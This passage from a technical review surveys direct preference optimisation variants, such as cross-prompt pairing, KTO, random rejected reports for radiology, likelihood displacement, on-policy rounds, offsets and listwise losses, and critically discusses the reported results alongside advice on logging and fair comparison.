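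| JPO, cross-prompt labels only | 71.7% | – |

JPO beat DPO by 5.2 points on summaries and 3.3 on assistant answers, but it used about twice as many labels. For summaries, there were roughly 7,200 decided within-prompt comparisons and 7,700 cross-prompt ones. The run with half of each kind is a fairer comparison because it used as many labels as DPO, and it beat DPO by 4.2 points. The extra labels probably made little difference, since with cross-prompt labels alone, the win rate changed by less than a point between 4,000 and 9,000 comparisons.

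Sampling error is harder to estimate here because each win rate is an average over three sampling temperatures. The 95% margin for a difference would be about 3 points if the three sets of answers were independent, and nearly 6 if the extra sets added no information. The 4.2-point lead falls between these two margins.

On summaries, KTO scored 71.4% without cross-prompt labels, matching JPO at equal dataset size, so changing the loss function helped as much as changing the labels. The evidence for JPO is stronger on assistant answers, where it beat both other methods by more than 3 points, although it used the larger dataset.

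For AlpacaEval, Bansal and colleagues paired chosen responses from UltraFeedback with rejected responses to other prompts. Rather than collect new labels, they assumed, as in RPO, that the chosen response was better. JPO's length-corrected win rate was 1.8 points above DPO's, a difference about the size of the sampling error.

### A reference point from mismatched responses

The researchers behind *KTO* (2024), Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, removed the pairs altogether. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation takes its name from two psychologists who found that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. It trains on single responses, each marked good or bad. Write ℓ for a response's log-ratio, log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. With the default settings the loss is

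1 − σ( β(ℓ − z₀) ) for a good response, and 1 − σ( β(z₀ − ℓ) ) for a bad one.

The reference point z₀ should be the average log-ratio of the model's own responses, but sampling those during training is slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a batch with the next prompt's response (x₁ with y₂, x₂ with y₃), and the last prompt with y₁. It averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. The matched pairs would give a poor estimate because people often selected those responses for being especially good or bad.

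Suppose the mismatched log-ratios are 1.5, 0.3 and −0.3. Then z₀ is 0.5, and at β = 0.1 a good response with a log-ratio of 2 has a loss of 1 − σ(0.15) ≈ 0.463. If the model starts to favour long answers whatever the prompt, and all the log-ratios rise by 1, z₀ also rises by 1 and the loss stays at 0.463. To reduce the loss, the model has to raise good responses by more than it raises responses to other prompts. This incentive is indirect because KTO treats z₀ as a constant when it computes the gradient, so training never pushes the mismatched responses down.

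KTO also compares responses across prompts, in that it uses one z₀ for the whole batch. However, the implicit reward is still offset by β log Z(x), which varies by prompt, so equally good answers to different prompts can be at different distances from z₀.

In one experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback. The table shows percentage accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) and difficult reasoning tasks (BBH).

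| Training | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without z₀ | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |

The GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a test on 200 problems. If so, the margin of error for a difference is nearly 10 points. KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO exceeds that margin, but the 4-point loss from removing the reference point z₀ does not. The reference point may well help, since BBH accuracy also fell without it, but KTO kept most of its advantage when it was removed.

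The last row is the most useful for developers with unpaired data. KTO beat DPO even though it was trained on only one response per prompt, and so on half as much text. In a second test, on the OpenAssistant dataset, using one response per prompt cut the training data by 72%. KTO's win rate was 63.1% and DPO's was 60.0%, a difference too small to show which method was better.

Other researchers have had mixed results with KTO. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, it scored 8 points higher than DPO on Llama 2 13B and 11 points lower on Mistral 7B. The learning rate may be one reason. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO works best with a rate 2 to 10 times DPO's, while Yin and colleagues list only one rate, the usual one for DPO.

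### Random reports as rejected responses

A mismatched response can also serve as the rejected response in an ordinary pair. *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (Samokhin, Shirokikh and colleagues, 2025) applies this to models that write reports on chest X-rays. The chosen response is the radiologist's report on the image, and the rejected one is a report on a different image, drawn at random from the batch. The method needs no judge, reward model or new data. The model scores both reports given the same image, so Z(x) cancels and the usual DPO loss applies.

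Each report is the chosen response for its own image and, on average, the rejected response for one other image. As in IOPO, the model therefore can't predict the label from length or style alone. This suits the task because report-writing models tend to produce common phrases regardless of what the image shows.

The researchers applied the method to five existing models. They measured quality with a score designed to agree with experts' judgments, and inverted it so that higher is better.

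| Test set | Models that improved | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 5 of 5 | +0.6% to +2.6% |
| CheXpert Plus | 5 of 5 | +1.3% to +7.5% |
| IU X-ray | 2 of 5 | −3.1% to +8.7% |

Nine of the ten gains on the first two datasets were statistically significant. Results were mixed on IU X-ray, which has a different reporting style and was not used in training. A radiologist compared 100 reports from one model before and after training, and preferred the new report in 33 cases and the old one in 7. The difference is large, but it reflects one person's opinion of one model.

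A more detailed report isn't always more accurate. One new report that Samokhin and colleagues present as an improvement mentions both a large and a "small to moderate" collection of fluid around the right lung. The experiments also lack a control in which the models train for longer on the correct reports, so some of the gain could come from the extra training.

Random rejection causes different problems in different tasks. Many chest X-rays are normal, so a report on one healthy patient may also fit another. Training on that pair then teaches the model to prefer one doctor's wording. For a general chatbot, random responses are more likely to be too easy to reject, and a filter like RRM's could help with that.

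### Evidence on newer models

RPO's experiments used Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and JPO's used Mistral 7B, all models from 2023. No independent replication of either method on newer models seems to be available. Replications of RPO are hard to search for because two unrelated methods have the same initials, the reverse preference optimisation of Huang and colleagues and the hint-based method in *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (2025). *RePO* (2025) compares its own loss with seven others, including KTO but not RPO or JPO. Bansal and colleagues discuss RPO but don't test it against JPO. There is slightly more evidence for KTO, which its developers later ran on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models.

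If the true difference between RPO and DPO is the 6.3 points measured on Mistral 7B, a replication would need only about 740 test prompts for an 80% chance of detecting it, even without matching the two models' results prompt by prompt. Adding a DPO run with β at 0.05 or lower would be more important, to check that the gain comes from comparing answers across prompts.

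## What synthetic pairs do in direct preference optimisation

Most developers who use DPO keep its original comparison, between two responses to one prompt. With m for the margin, the gradient of the loss on one pair is

−β [1 − σ(m)] · [ ∇log π(y_c|x) − ∇log π(y_r|x) ],

where ∇log π(y|x) is the change in the model's parameters that raises a response's log-probability fastest. The update depends only on the difference between the two responses, and the loss contains no separate term for the probability of the chosen one.

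Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives each response a log-probability of −100. The table shows two ways training could change these log-probabilities.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Run A | −105 | −125 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Run B | −90 | −110 | 2 | 0.127 |

In run A, both responses have become less likely, the chosen one by a factor of about 150. In run B, the chosen response is about 22,000 times as likely as before. The loss is the same in both runs, so DPO training does not favour either outcome.

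### Why the chosen response can lose probability

Steps towards the chosen response can make it less likely because both responses depend on the same parameters. Write g_c and g_r for the two gradients in the second bracket. A small step in the direction g_c − g_r changes the log-probability of the chosen response in proportion to

‖g_c‖² − g_c·g_r,

and widens the gap in proportion to ‖g_c − g_r‖², which is never negative. If g_c is (1, 0) and g_r is (2, 1), the chosen response changes by 1 − 2 = −1 and the rejected one by 2 − 5 = −3. The gap grows by 2 while both fall. This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response has the larger one.

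*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". Several groups had already noticed it and attributed it to limited model capacity, long responses or the earlier supervised fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues reproduced it by training on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

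| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Other meanings that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none notable |

In the last row the probability went mainly to other spellings of "yes", which does no harm, but in the first row it went to the opposite answer. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and another token gains probability according to how well its list matches the difference between the lists for "No" and "Never". Subtracting the lists removes what the two tokens share, including their negative meaning, so nothing in the update favours negative answers over positive ones.

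For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that a developer can compute before training. Let H_c be the sum of the model's internal states over all tokens of the chosen response, and H_r the same for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

H_c·H_r − ‖H_c‖².

The score has the same form as the condition on the gradients, with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts that the chosen response will lose probability. The researchers trained models on separate groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with low, middling and high scores. The probability of the chosen responses fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, previously suspected as a cause, did not predict the falls. Two responses that share few words can therefore still cause displacement if the model represents them similarly.

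In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on one pair raised the probability of the chosen response and of others with a similar meaning. With many pairs, the steps for one pair also changed the probabilities of related responses in other pairs, sometimes in the wrong direction. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites an analysis in which DPO depended strongly on the earlier supervised fine-tuning and tended to lower the probability of the rejected response before raising that of the chosen one.

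### Refusals that became less likely

Synthetic pairs for safety training are especially prone to displacement, because a fairly safe model often gives two refusals to the same prompt. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from the model they were about to train. They used a judge model to identify refusals, which they preferred over non-refusals, and a reward model to choose between two responses of the same type. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals.

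DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma 2B from 80.5% to 54.8%. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, so bad labels were not the cause. Pairs with two refusals and pairs with two harmful answers each lowered the refusal rate.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall and raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again. The filter mostly removed pairs in which both responses were of the same type. A developer who already has the judge's labels could try a simpler filter that keeps only pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer.

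### Adding a term for likelihood

The other common remedy adds −λ log π(y_c|x) to the loss, which pushes the model to make the chosen response more probable. In the refusal experiment, this also prevented the fall, but it raised refusals less than filtering did.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* tested the term on UltraFeedback, where it did much worse. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates in percent. DPOP penalises the model when the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model. The method in the last row averages log-probabilities over tokens and penalises any change in the combined probability of the two responses.

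| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 23.7 | 21.7 | 9.0 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 20.1 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| DPOP | 18.2 | 15.9 | 4.4 |
| DPO with combined probability held steady | 25.5 | 25.0 | 9.9 |

The likelihood term left the Llama model far below its starting point, probably because the chosen responses came from other models and the term trained Llama to imitate answers worse than its own. In the refusal experiment, by contrast, the model being trained had written the chosen responses itself. However, on seven tests of knowledge and common sense, the term raised Mistral's average by 3.9 points, while plain DPO lowered it by 2.8.

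Plain DPO improved all three models on AlpacaEval even though it can make chosen responses less likely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* traces much of the lost probability to a few tokens. In the Llama model, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in a response typically dropped by about 10. One such token would be enough to explain the fall of 5 in run A, even if other tokens in the response gained slightly.

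Displacement remains common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) treats the DPO margin as a proxy for good behaviour, which works when one response in a pair is clearly better than the other.

### The model's own responses or another model's

A preference pair is most directly useful for training when the rejected response is one the model might write. If another model wrote the pair, DPO may mostly lower the probability of text that was already improbable. This is the main argument for on-policy data. Tajwar and colleagues made it in 2024, based on experiments in which methods with on-policy sampling did better.

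Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, found that whether on-policy data is the best choice depends on the model. They ran two rounds of DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using either the dataset's responses or the model's own in each round. One reward model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates.

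| Responses in round 1, then round 2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Dataset | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Dataset, dataset | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Dataset, own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, dataset | 36.4 | about 22 | 5.7 |
| Own, own | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

Llama did best on its own responses in both rounds. Zephyr, which had received only supervised fine-tuning, did best on the dataset's responses in the first round and its own in the second. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer, and later needs high-quality ones. A simpler explanation also fits. Zephyr's initial answers were short, averaging about 820 characters, and choosing the best of a few weak samples still gives a weak response. Phi-2's scores differ so little that they provide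 weaker evidence about either explanation.

*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, compared training EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter model, on its own preference pairs and on pairs from a 3-billion-parameter model. EuroLLM's own pairs improved results in 10 of 14 settings, while the smaller model's pairs added at most 1.7 points and often nothing. *CroCo* attributes the difference to which model wrote the responses, not to their quality. That may be right, but the other model was a third of EuroLLM's size, so its responses could also differ in quality.

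### How good the chosen response has to be

The quality of the chosen response can matter more than its source. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers collected five responses per prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on different pairings. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates. The starting model scored 12.7.

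| Chosen | Rejected | Open Assistant prompts | UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best | Medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected one from high to worst added 2.9. A better chosen response also widens the gap between the two responses, so the researchers measured the two effects separately. Better chosen responses added 7 to 9 points when the gap stayed roughly constant, while making the gap two to three times as wide with the same chosen responses added only about 1 point.

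The effect was smaller on other benchmarks. Between the bottom and top rows, the UltraFeedback models' scores rose by 1.1 points on school mathematics and 0.9 on following precise instructions. This may be why the delta learning experiments, which started from the same Tülu model but averaged 11 benchmarks, found little benefit from chosen responses much better than the model's own.

Pan and colleagues also argue from theory that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve. With C(y) and R(y) again for the probabilities of drawing y as the chosen and as the rejected response, independently, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

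π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [C(y)/R(y)]^(1/β).

If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the optimal model's distribution is exactly C, so the model learns to write like the chosen responses. But developers usually set β near 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. Suppose the reference model and the rejected responses both give a good answer 50% of the time, and the chosen responses 60% of the time. The optimal model then gives the good answer 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. In principle, the model can therefore do better than the chosen responses, although a single pass over the data may stop well short of the optimum.

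The same researchers examined a mixed design that pairs a fixed set of excellent chosen responses with new rejected responses from the current model. They show that for small β this is nearly the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Because probabilities sum to one, the average of ∇log π(y|x) over the model's own responses is zero. When margins are small, every pair has about the same weight, so the push away from the rejected responses averages out.

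The experimental results were consistent with this. On UltraFeedback, the mixed design scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 36.5 for fixed pairs of best and worst responses and 35.8 for supervised fine-tuning. The fixed pairs did better on truthfulness, scoring 62.2 against 58.0 for the mixed design and 57.1 for supervised fine-tuning. A model can evidently learn something from other models' bad responses that it does not learn from its own average responses.

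A small amount of on-policy data also helped. Replacing 10% of the data with pairs whose rejected response came from the model being trained raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4, and replacing 20% raised it to 39.2. When the chosen responses were poor, replacing 10% raised the score only from 25.8 to 27.7. Pan and colleagues warn against relying heavily on on-policy data, but they cite other researchers for this and tested no share above 20%. Llama's results from rounds that used only on-policy data suggest that how much on-policy data is useful depends on the model.

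### Running on-policy rounds

In an on-policy round, the developer makes best-against-worst pairs from the current model's responses and runs DPO on them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a version that generates new pairs at every training step. Larger rounds are easier to run because generation and training can alternate on the same hardware, but the responses are slightly out of date by the end of each round.

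The developer also has to decide whether to replace the reference model between rounds. If each round reaches its optimum for the same reward and the trained model becomes the next reference, then after k rounds

π_k(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(k·r(x, y)/β).

If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, three rounds at β = 0.1 move the model as far as one round at β = 0.033. Keeping the original reference avoids this build-up but also limits how much later rounds can add.

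Repeated rounds of sampling and training can make the model worse even when each round lowers the loss. Responses become more alike as the model improves, so the scorer's errors decide more of the labels and displacement becomes more likely. In a safety dataset, for example, more and more of the pairs will consist of two refusals. Any fault in the scorer also compounds, because the next round samples from a model that has already learned to exploit it.

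The easiest effect to see is that answers get longer. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, Llama's answers grew from 1,924 characters to 2,014 after one round of training on its own responses and to 2,473 after two. In the second round, the raw win rate rose by 16 points and the length-corrected rate by 10.5, so longer answers probably account for about a third of the apparent improvement.

A developer can check whether a model is ready for on-policy rounds by comparing its best sampled response with the dataset's chosen response to the same prompt. If the dataset's response usually wins, as it probably would have for Zephyr, starting with the dataset makes sense. New prompts in each round make it easier to tell real progress from memorisation.

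### Using the size of a preference

A scorer usually gives more information than which response won. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, use the difference between the two scores. With h for the implicit reward and s for the score, their loss is

−log σ( h(x, y_c) − h(x, y_r) − Δ ), where Δ = α log(s_c − s_r).

The offset Δ is α times the logarithm of the difference between the two responses' scores, and the experiments mostly use α = 1. The offset is meant to require a wider margin when one response is much better, but the logarithm also makes it negative for score differences below 1. A difference of 2 gives an offset of 0.69, and a difference of 0.1 gives −2.3. At the start of training, when the margin m is zero, the factor 1 − σ(m) in the DPO gradient is 0.5 for every pair. With the offset, the factor becomes 0.67 for the pair with a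 difference of 2 and 0.09 for the pair with a difference of 0.1. Much of the method's effect may therefore come from giving almost no weight to pairs with close scores.

The researchers varied β and plotted each trained model's reward against its distance from the starting model. On positive film reviews, the offset version supplied 66% to 100% of the best trade-offs between the two, depending on the size of the dataset. It also nearly halved toxic output with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while plain DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods produced similar results.

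Both experiments used a classifier to label the pairs and set the offsets, and apparently also to score the results. The summarisation experiment is a more independent test, because people scored the training summaries and GPT-4 judged the trained models. In that experiment, the offset version beat DPO in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at five sampling temperatures, an average of 53.6%. With 100 prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points for each figure and at least 4.4 for the average, so the test does not establish a gain over DPO.

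If the scorer has rated more than two responses, DPO can use them all at once. For a full ranking from y₁, the best, to y_N, Rafailov and colleagues' derivation gives the loss

−Σ_k log[ exp(h_k) / Σ_{j≥k} exp(h_j) ],

where h_k is the implicit reward of y_k. Each term asks for one response to beat all those ranked below it. β log Z(x) cancels as usual.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, instead give each response a target share t_i, with the shares adding up to 1. The loss is

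−Σ_i t_i log P_i, where P_i = exp(h_i) / Σ_j exp(h_j).

Training raises a response's implicit reward if its target exceeds its current share P_i and lowers it otherwise. If three responses have implicit rewards of 0.3, 0 and −0.3, their shares are 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24. With targets of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first reward rises, the third falls and the second hardly changes. The same formula handles unranked sets. If a judge accepts two of four responses, for example, each of the two can have a target of 0.5. With two responses and targets of 1 and 0, the loss is ordinary DPO.

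The table gives average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | DPO on pairs | Lists | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.7 | 46.2 | +2.5 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 36.8 | 40.0 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.4 | 63.3 | +4.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | 60.5 | 61.5 | +1.0 |

The list method also mixes the preferences from several criteria, such as helpfulness and honesty, in varying proportions. The helpfulness ratings alone gave an average of 45.6, apparently for the smallest Llama model, so most of the gain there does not depend on the mixing. But the pairwise baselines look weak. DPO and SimPO gave that model identical scores on two of the six benchmarks, which suggests that neither method changed it much.

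### Many pairs from few prompts

Making several pairs from one prompt takes less work than finding new prompts. Feng and Yang tested this approach in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (March 2026), using the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The model read three lines of a Shakespeare sonnet and continued the poem. Each pair used Shakespeare's continuation as the chosen response and one of the model's as the rejected response. They scored the model's continuations with chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a continuation shares with the original.

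| Pairs | Prompts | Gain over supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 97, also used for supervised fine-tuning | +0.19 |
| 65 | 65 new | +0.28 |
| 325 | the same 65 | 0 |

Even the two gains may be due to chance. The supervised model's score varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.28, and the researchers reported the best of several checkpoints on only 12 poems. The untrained model was one of those checkpoints, so the reported gain could not fall below zero. A gain of zero means that no checkpoint trained on the 325 pairs scored higher than the untrained model.

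Feng and Yang blame repetition. All five pairs from a prompt have the same chosen response, so the model saw each sonnet five times as often per pass. A standard formula shows how little such pairs may add. If the information in k pairs from one prompt has correlation ρ, then n prompts are worth

nk / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent pairs. At ρ = 0.5, the 325 pairs are worth about 108, and at ρ = 0.9 about 71.

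Reusing prompts can still work. The original DPO paper made six pairs from each of 25,000 film-review openings, and its training succeeded. The sonnet study used only 65 prompts, which is too few for almost any purpose, and its loss, as printed, has no reference model to limit how far the language model moves from its starting point. The study also has no run with 325 different prompts, so it cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of longer training. Its advice is still sensible, because in the researchers' supervised experiments on a different task, two passes over 283,000 examples beat ten passes over 28,300 in about the same time.

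### What to log during training

Because the loss does not show displacement, developers should log the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses separately, on both training and held-out pairs. In run A, the margin and the loss would look excellent while the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −100 to −105.

A falling probability curve calls for further checks, but it isn't necessarily a reason to stop training. The lowest token probability in each response shows whether a few tokens account for the fall. Neither measure shows which other responses became more likely, so the developer also needs to sample new responses to a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals. The set should include unsafe prompts, and the developer should log refusals and average response length.

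The loss on individual pairs is also useful to track. Huang, Ban and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization*, followed 16 pairs over 30,000 training steps and found that their relative difficulty kept changing. A filter applied once before training can therefore become outdated. If a pair's loss stays high throughout training, its label is worth rechecking, since flipping 20% of the labels clearly damaged DPO in the same study.

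### Comparing two runs fairly

A developer with four scored responses to each of 10,000 prompts can train on all six possible pairs per prompt or only on the best against the worst. One pass over each dataset would give the larger one six times as many updates, so the runs below all process 60,000 pairs.

| Run | Prompts | Pairs per prompt | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 10,000 | 1 | 6 |
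| All pairs | 10,000 | 6 | 1 |
| More prompts | 60,000 | 1 | 1 |

The first two runs use the same prompts and the same amount of training, so the difference between their results shows what the extra pairs add. The last two use the same number of pairs, so comparing them shows how much reusing prompts hurts performance, although the last run also needs six times as many sampled responses. The simplest way to compare two methods that choose or label pairs differently is to give both the same prompts and the same number of pairs after filtering.

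For a fair comparison, β and the learning rate should be tuned with the same number of trials for each method. Offsets and lists change the strength of the updates, so reusing DPO's settings can favour either DPO or the method compared with it. Amini and colleagues reduce this problem by plotting reward against distance from the starting model, which lets them compare methods at similar distances instead of at one arbitrary setting.

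The developer should report raw and length-corrected win rates, along with the average answer length. The correction is only an estimate, so comparing only answers of similar length is a useful check. The prompts used for tuning should not reappear in the final test, but *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* chose its settings on the first version of AlpacaEval and reported results on the second, which has the same prompts.

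Judges tend to favour students of models related to them, so the test judge should be unrelated to the model that labelled the pairs. Repeating the training with different random seeds shows whether a difference of a point or two is consistent across runs. Pan and colleagues averaged three such runs.
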